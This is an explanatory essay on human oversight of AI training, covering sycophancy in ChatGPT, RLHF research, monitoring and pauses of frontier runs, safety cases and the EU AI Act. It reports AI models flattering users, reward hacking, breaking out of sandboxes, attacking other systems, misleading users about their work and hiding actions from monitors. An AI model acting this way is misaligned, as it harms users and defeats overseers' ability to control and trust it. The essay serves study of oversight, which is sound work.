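The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The version of the article in Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes a candidate called HH that stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway, according to The Decoder's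 summary of the reporting, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

If OpenAI's version is correct, the people in charge set aside a vague warning in favour of measurable results, whereas the New York Times's version implies that they overruled an accurate diagnosis. In both versions, testers had doubts before the release, but favourable results from users outweighed them.

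In its May account, OpenAI writes that "we decided to launch the model" because of the positive signals from users, and calls this "the wrong call". OpenAI has not named the people who made the decision.

### How OpenAI withdrew the update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. It had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Over the following two days, staff monitored how people used the model and what users reported. By Sunday, they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted.

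Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday, 28 April, the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Members of the public had complained widely. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports of a chatbot that praised almost any idea and supported delusions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and a lack of accountability.

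The version restored after the withdrawal dated from March and also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. In an early sign of trouble that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's (2025) reprint of the New York Times article. These users were enthusiastic, so a count of satisfied customers would have included them.

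OpenAI promised several changes to its training and testing:

- It would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.
- It would test for sycophancy before each release.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good.
- Spot checks by experts would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
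- It would announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations.

The rule about blocking releases is the most important because it deals directly with the decision that failed. But OpenAI did not say that expert testers could block a release themselves, and the company would decide how much their doubts counted.

### What each group could do

| Group | What they saw | Part in training | Warning | Power to stop the release |
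|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Separate answers, often without context | Comparisons that teach a reward model; their share in this update is unknown | None known | None |
| Users who clicked a thumb | Their own conversations with earlier versions | A new reward signal | A thumbs-down, which counted only as part of a total | None |
| Users in the A/B test | The update, before its general release | None known for this update | No clear warning, since the results were favourable | None |
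| Expert testers | The update, in long conversations | None known | Doubts before the release | None that OpenAI describes |
| Users who complained | The update, after its release | None for the version they complained about | Detailed reports of flattery | Public pressure only |
| OpenAI's decision-makers | Test results, user data and testers' comments | Final say over signals and weights | None known | Full |

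The same person could belong to several of these groups. Someone who clicked thumbs-up in March may have been in the A/B test in April and complained after the release. Their clicks pushed the model towards agreeing with users, even if they never wanted a flattering chatbot.

The expert testers came closest to overseeing the model, because they examined its behaviour as a whole and were looking for faults. Of the conditions set by Sterz and colleagues, they had epistemic access but little causal power. The decision-makers had the power to stop the release, but they gave more weight to averages from user trials than to the people who had studied the model closely.

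OpenAI accepted that it was "ultimately our responsibility" to interpret user feedback correctly. This matters because users who clicked thumbs-up had only said whether they liked an answer, yet could easily be blamed. The public acted informally as a forum in Bovens's sense, and its criticism led to a second, fuller explanation, but it could not require OpenAI to publish the weights or the testers' comments.

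### Why people approve of answers that do not help them

People can prefer an answer that is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

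In a preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a sycophantic model, which endorsed their actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the others talked to a non-sycophantic one. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic model felt 25% more strongly that they had been right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

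Trust therefore rose as the advice became less useful, whereas well-calibrated trust would have fallen. A company that looked only at ratings and return visits would have concluded that the sycophantic model was better. The experiment measured what people said they would do about a conflict, not what they did later, so the effect on real relationships may be smaller. The result on ratings is more direct because developers collect ratings.

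The harm may also fall on someone who gives no feedback. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user who decides not to apologise to her sister may well click thumbs-up, and her sister has no way to rate the response.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides similar evidence from real use of another chatbot, Claude. It examines conversations on Claude.ai that could leave people less in control of their own lives in ways they would regret. Such conversations were a small minority, but those with moderate or severe potential for this harm received thumbs-up more often than average. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage them. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have a lasting wish to hand decisions over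 to someone else. If so, their approval would reflect a stable preference, but it would still be a poor guide to whether the chatbot left them in control.

Training can then make a modest preference much stronger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this step mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In a simplified form of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

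In the café example, 70% of raters preferred the praise, which gave it a lead of 0.85 points. Suppose the model originally praised the plan 40% of the time and pointed out the mistake 60% of the time. Training then has this effect:

| Strength of training (β) | Chance that the model praises the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 89% |

Strong training makes the model praise the plan more often than raters preferred the praise. The effect is much weaker if the model rarely made this mistake before training. If it praised the plan only 1% of the time, training with a β of 2 would raise this to about 5%.

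A majority of raters who prefer agreement is not always enough to produce a bias toward it, because the strength of a preference also counts. Suppose raters choose between agreement and correction in ten pairs of answers. In nine pairs, 60% prefer agreement, but in the tenth, where agreement would be dangerous, 99% prefer correction. Correction then has the higher average score under the standard formula, so raters who firmly reject the worst flattery can offset many mild preferences for agreement.

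Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They took questions from established tests and added a user's false belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On about 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. When the researchers generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions but decreased on the others.

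RLHF therefore does not always lead to flattery, and on most of these questions it would favour the truthful answer. The 30–40% figure also comes from questions designed to get the model to agree, so it does not estimate how often ordinary chatbot users receive flattering answers.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that people are more likely to reward agreement when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistaken belief in the question. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks are riskier than contractors' ratings, since the person who clicks has usually written the question. Contractors can also be drawn to supportive answers, but they have no personal stake in a stranger's question.

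The direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the café example, a penalty of 0.85 would cancel the advantage of the praise and return its probability to 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty chosen this way changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy, though it does not remove sycophancy that was already there. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when the user only hints at that belief. Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing some human ratings with feedback from written rules or other models.

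### People also exposed the fault

The April update is evidence both for and against human involvement. The automated evaluations did not detect the flattery, but some expert testers noticed that something was wrong, and users reported it within days. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up.

Complaints were more informative than clicks because people could describe a problem that OpenAI had not decided to measure. A thumbs-down might mean that an answer was wrong, slow or rude. A user who writes that the chatbot called them divine has identified the fault, and a developer can look for it elsewhere. Reducing human feedback to a score had helped cause the problem, which users then helped solve by explaining what they had seen.

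This defence of human feedback has limits. The complaints came after the update had gone to the general public, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. They were also about flattery that was easy to notice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated it more highly, so a milder version of the April update might have drawn few complaints and many thumbs-up.

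Expert testers are better able to detect milder flattery, because they know what to look for and are not asking for advice about their own lives. They can also report problems before an update reaches the public. In April 2025, OpenAI could easily have acted on its testers' doubts without interrupting a training run, by keeping the existing version in place while it investigated.

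## Human supervision of frontier training runs in 2026

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, can now do damage while still in training, because they learn by carrying out tasks on computers and sometimes reach systems they were not meant to touch. The flattering ChatGPT update could only harm users after its release, so keeping the old version in place would have prevented the harm. Withholding a release does not prevent damage during training. Somebody has to be able to stop the training itself, as both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic did in 2026.

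### What staff can see during a run

In a large RL run, a model trains in many environments. Each environment has a task, the tools the model may use, and a program called a grader that scores the result.

Scores are the easiest thing to watch. A rising average may mean that the model is improving, or that it has found a way to earn points without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. To tell the difference, staff can read samples of the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this "chain of thought" sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. But a model can also cheat without mentioning it. Developers also use monitors, which are programs that send alerts to staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore commits the company to measuring, during training, how reliably monitors can detect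 unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discovered a problem in February 2026 through odd remarks in the writing of a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was piling up disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Staff returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing. Going back to that copy removed the habits, whereas raters can only make a bad habit less likely.

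### Why nobody can read everything

If a training run produces a million transcripts of 20,000 words each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 80 minutes to read each one and more than 660 years of full-time work to read them all.

Developers therefore leave most of the reading to programs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful programs, which search the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly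 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, so an hour can pass between the first suspicion and a pause. That is too slow to block single actions the way the Atari overseer did. But OpenAI can halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

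False alarms make the staff's job harder. If ten of the million transcripts contain a serious violation, a monitor that catches nine of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless transcripts will send staff about 1,009 alerts. Only nine of these are real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. Checking them all at half an hour each would take about 500 hours.

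Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty environments, which then stayed in training too long. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April 2026, it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and readmitted them only after repairs.

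Supervisors also have to keep some of what they see out of the training signal. If a grader penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and go on cheating. Unlike ratings and corrections, which are useful because the model learns from them, monitoring is useful only as long as the model does not learn to evade it. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its runs.

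### The pauses

| Work that stopped | What prompted the pause | Length | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL training of its latest models intended for release | An attack by its agents in July and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The same events | Until 28 August | Smaller trial runs, more evidence of good behaviour and new security requirements |
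| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Break-ins by its models during outside tests | Several weeks, and longer for some | A program that detects escape attempts, plus manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model that reached the internet in September | 11 days | Simulated escape attempts, repairs and better shutdown systems |

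OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. It immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and then decided case by case which could resume. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage.

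On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. A White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government it planned to delay the release. On 18 August, OpenAI publicly disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks.

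The largest run stayed on hold for another ten days. On 18 August, OpenAI still wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements but does not state what results the run had to achieve, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and it found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the incidents dated back to April, so the first went unnoticed for about three months. An outside partner's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after the event. Although the break-ins happened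 in tests, the company also paused higher-risk training environments. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending manual review or an updated detector.

The September incident occurred about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, then announced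 the resumption on 23 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

Neither company names the person who ordered a pause in any of its August posts. Both write "we" instead, as OpenAI did in its account of the flattering update.

OpenAI has also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that researchers had raised concerns about the model during internal testing. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI acted on these researchers' concerns, unlike those of the expert testers in April 2025, but the researchers also had poor test results to support them.

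### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using it for AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

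On 28 September 2026, with its training still paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The 30-minute rule lets a run continue until something suspicious happens, whereas the proposal would require a documented argument for continuing even if nothing suspicious had happened.

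The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures OpenAI plans. People and AI agents would check the training data for tasks that reward cheating. Graders would not see the model's reasoning, so that training could not teach it to hide its plans. Developers would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, since a model might behave well only then. Monitors would alert somebody on call and automatically pause a run before it did harm, and nobody could alter the stored transcripts.

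In thezvi's outline of the proposal, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would share responsibility for approving a run. Staff could formally dissent by describing how the run might go wrong. The company would keep the ability to return to an earlier version, investigate incidents and publish its findings.

This would get expert testers' objections more attention than they received in April 2025, because someone would have to consider them before a run went ahead. But all three approvers are senior managers in a company that loses time and money when training stops. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff as approvers. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it, which seems right because the attempt still reveals a fault in the model.

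The guidelines cover RL training but not the use of a finished model, even inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model with faults that testing missed and that appeared only during limited internal use, so a good safety case for training would not have been enough for that model.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. One difficulty is deciding what the argument covers. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers begin by defining the system's boundary and operating conditions, but he doubts that this works for advanced AI. The September incident illustrates the difficulty, because an argument that assumes a model has no internet access provides little assurance once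 the model has found a way to get it.

### The case for and against slower training

The best argument for slowing down is that people found serious faults when they took the time to look. They found problems in more than a tenth of Anthropic's environments during its freeze, and ways out of OpenAI's sandboxes during its 11-day pause.

Anthropic also tested the effect of leaving such faults in place by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. This suggests that checking environments carefully prevents real harm. However, the experiment deliberately concentrated the faults, and Anthropic does not believe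 that cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

Testing a finished model is a poor substitute for checking its training. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the summer's incidents.

Slower training is also expensive. As part of a wider security effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

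Competition makes these costs harder to accept. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026 and argued against one developer pausing alone. A careful company that falls behind may leave the most powerful models to less careful companies. OpenAI made a similar point in November, when it cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

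This argument is stronger against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI lost 11 days in September but closed several escape routes. The argument also supports coordination, which both companies now favor.

Another objection to pausing is that it delays what developers learn from using their models. OpenAI discovered the faults of its long-running model only by letting employees work with it, and it regards this as support for gradual release. But OpenAI also paused access to that model while it added monitoring and new tests, so learning from use can include pauses.

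Some critics think the new procedures will not slow developers enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He also argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure would approve dangerous models.

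His first objection applies less to OpenAI's proposal, which would require documentation during training as well as before deployment. The second is harder to answer, since OpenAI concedes that its safety cases will be less rigorous than those in older industries. A weak safety case could be worse than none if it led managers to trust a run they would otherwise have watched more closely.

### Outside evaluators and accountability

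In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge. Evaluators who work inside a company can examine a training run directly, while those outside have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. They can also talk to the researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms give them less access than Altman promised.

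Under Apollo's terms, a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other questions, whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers and whether monitors would notice if they did. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

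An earlier pilot review shows the value of outside access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported their findings on 22 October.

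The embedded evaluators are only partly a forum in Bovens's sense. They can question and judge OpenAI within limits, but the terms thezvi quotes cover access and publication, not any power to halt a run. If OpenAI ignores a report, the main consequence is bad publicity, which is mild for a company that already had a lot of it over the summer.

Inside OpenAI, a safety advisory group may review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee could hold managers to account if it asked hard questions and overruled them, but it belongs to the same organisation. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that new rules would not be enough without a more careful culture. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he takes nuclear power plants as his model,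 where backup systems guard against human error.

It is difficult for outsiders to hold a developer responsible without good records. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes it hard to verify a company's claims or establish liability after harm. Transcripts that nobody can alter would help if a court or regulator could obtain them.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI has safeguards that a third party has approved. A court could impose much heavier consequences than an evaluator can, though commentators have questioned whether the case would survive a free-speech defence. Existing legal duties do not cover every training run. The risk procedures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to laws in California and the European Union, apply to released models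 and only in some cases to models used internally.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to write their own rules, and plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on the abilities of future models. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The proposal would measure abilities partly by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published such figures for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Until someone outside the company can enforce them, a frontier developer that decides to continue a risky run answers mainly to its own managers and board.

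## What EU law asks of people during training, and who answers for the result

Public authorities can enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, has other duties.

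The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants. Others are high-risk because they belong to products, such as medical devices, that are already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A company can train an office spam filter without following these rules, even if the filter blocks someone's job application, because it is in neither group.

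Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, which companies can adapt to many tasks.

### What providers must do while they build a system

The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes amendments from July 2026, lists annotation and labelling among the practices that providers of high-risk systems must manage. These providers must also state what they assume the data measure, and look for and address biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or rights. The data must be representative enough for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors.

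Article 10 regulates labelling but gives labellers no powers. It does not require a second opinion on difficult items or a way for labellers to object to their instructions, so even well-managed labelling can produce thousands of labels that follow the same bad rule.

Providers must write technical documentation before they release the system and keep it up to date. Small companies can use a simplified form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, including the origin of the training data, the labelling procedures, the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. The "responsible persons" must date and sign the test reports. The labels need no signature, and the description of the labelling procedures need not show who labelled what. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for this documentation,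 on the grounds that a fixed structure makes audits easier.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence what those systems learn next. Suppose a program ranks 900 job applicants and later retrains on the recruiters' choices, which in effect label its data. If the recruiters read only the top 100 applications, the program gets no evidence about the other 800. It may keep ranking similar people low, and the recruiters will not see the mistake.

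The rules for general-purpose models require less detail about labelling. Under Article 53, providers must document how they trained and tested a model and show this to the authorities on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. They must also publish a summary of the training content. The minimum documentation, set out in Annex XI of the Act, covers training methods, what the model is designed to optimise, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data, but the annex does not mention labelling. A company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks would presumably have to record that it did so, but it is less clear that it would have to record who its paid raters were or how often they disagreed.

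Most of these rules apply later than the EU first planned:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in the products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Commission's current *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules, including those on labelling and human oversight, do not yet apply.

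The European Parliament and Council made the changes in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of 8 July 2026. According to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law also weakened a duty to train staff. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

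### Oversight during use is a separate duty

The Act's article on human oversight concerns finished systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. The design should also help them remember that people tend to rely too readily on automatic advice.

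This is similar to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. For a program that ranks job applicants, the overseer might be a recruiter, who can move a candidate up the list or ignore the list. She cannot see the labels or halt the training, which probably ended before her employer bought the program. Article 14 requires the provider to do some work during development, such as building the stop button, but it does not require anyone to be able to stop a training run.

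The difference is especially clear for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities. No similar rule requires two people to confirm a label in the training data, even though a wrong label can affect every later identification.

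artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* page contains a broader aim, that people should be able to ensure that a system's impacts "are addressed over the system's lifecycle". That could include retraining a system after complaints. But recitals explain the purpose of a law and do not create duties by themselves. A recruiter who notices a pattern of unfair rankings can report it, and the provider's duty to monitor its product may then lead to retraining. Until that happens, she can only correct the rankings she sees.

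### Following one rejection back through the records

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. The program learned from 20,000 old CVs that freelance labellers had marked as suitable or unsuitable. A hospital uses it to rank 900 applicants for a nursing post, and the hospital's recruiter reads the top 100 applications. The program ranks a nurse with ten years' experience 812th. She complains, and an investigator asks the company for its records.

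The records show that the program marks people down for long breaks in employment. The nurse had spent three years caring for her father. Of the 20,000 CVs, 1,500 had a break of more than a year, and the labellers had marked 1,380 of these, or 92%, as unsuitable.

The investigator finds the **labeller** who marked one of these CVs, which also belonged to a carer. She had seen the whole CV, so she could have known that the label was unfair. But she had been instructed to reject anyone with a break of more than a year, and she had no authority to change that rule. If she had ignored it, her labels would have differed from everyone else's, and companies often choose labellers by how well they agree, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Changing one label among 20,000 would also have had almost no effect on the program.

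The **instruction writer** added the rule after talking to two recruiters. He could easily have known that parents, carers and people recovering from an illness often have breaks in employment, and he had the authority to change the wording. His rule assumes that such a break shows unsuitability, the kind of assumption Article 10 covers. If he had written this assumption down, his colleagues could have challenged it. But he never saw the trained program, so he did not know how strongly it would apply his rule to new applicants.

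The **engineer** did know how the program behaved, because she tested it on 2,000 CVs kept out of training, which the same labellers had marked under the same instructions. The program agreed with the labels on 90% of all the test CVs and on 96% of the 150 with a long break, because a simple rule is easy to learn. The test therefore made it look most accurate for the people it treated unfairly. To expose the fault, she would have needed fresh judgements from recruiters who had not seen the rule. They might have found 80 of the 150 suitable, whereas the labellers had marked only 12 as suitable. She had the authority to order that check and to refuse to sign the test report, but she could not stop the release.

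She could also have compared the rankings of different groups. Checking whether the program penalises people who have been ill requires health data, which EU privacy law specially protects. The Act's new Article 4a lets companies use such data to look for bias where this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. It applies before the high-risk rules do, so that providers can prepare.

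The **manager** who approved the release read a one-page summary containing the 90% figure. He had full authority to delay the release but did not know about the rule. He could have found out by asking who labelled the test data, and how. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A draft European standard on the same duties would have companies assign responsibility to top management, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Such a framework would make it harder for the manager to claim that checking the labels was somebody else's job.

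The labeller knew most about the individual CV but could change almost nothing, while the manager, who knew least, could stop the release. The instruction writer and the manager probably bear the most responsibility, because the writer could foresee the harm and rewrite the rule, and the manager could have discovered the rule by asking a simple question. The investigator does not need to settle this before acting, because the Act places its duties on the provider, here the company.

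The source of the unfairness is harder to trace if the company built its program on another developer's language model. Under Article 53, that developer must give the company enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits, but the developer can protect its trade secrets. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the models pose what the Act calls systemic risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company does not automatically take on the developer's duties by adapting the model. If the unfairness came from the tastes of the model's original raters, the records might show only which firm employed them.

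### Can anyone be responsible for what a machine has learned?

In the example, a person wrote the harmful rule, but programs can also learn patterns that nobody chose or noticed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be to blame for the results. On the traditional view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. The makers and operators of a machine that learns as it works lack that control because they cannot, even in principle, predict everything it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of blame cannot close.

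The argument depends on how precisely a person has to predict an outcome to control it. Any engineer can foresee that a program trained on hiring decisions may treat some groups unfairly, and can test for it, even though no engineer could have foreseen that this nurse would come 812th. A company that skips the test is negligent even if the particular error surprises it. The law can also make companies pay for damage when nobody was at fault. This compensates the victim but does not remove the gap, because someone can still suffer serious harm after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution.

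Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approached the problem differently in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wanted designers to prevent gaps from arising, and proposed a tracing condition. It requires that at least one person involved in designing or using a system meets two requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world.
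- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

This person does not need to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a collision but is still responsible for it, because the driver chose to drink before driving. In the same way, responsibility for the nurse's ranking can go back to decisions people made months before she applied.

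A signature on a form is not enough to meet the tracing condition. The engineer understands the program but may see its fairness as someone else's concern. The manager knows he will have to answer for the program but hasn't learned how it works. He was arguably in a position to learn, so how far the company fell short depends on how much he could have learned from the records. For very large models, perhaps nobody can understand the effects well enough. The condition would then count against using the model at all, a conclusion a developer is unlikely to accept.

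A company may instead be tempted to appoint somebody to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a largely automatic system fails, although they had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts emphasised the pilots' mistakes, but Elish argues that automation also shaped the situation in which they made them.

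The hospital's recruiter could easily become a crumple zone. The company could blame her for not overriding the ranking, because she had the power to do so, even though she would have had to read 812 applications to reach the nurse's. Labellers face a similar risk. If the company attributed the nurse's rejection to "labelling errors", it would be blaming people who had followed their instructions correctly.

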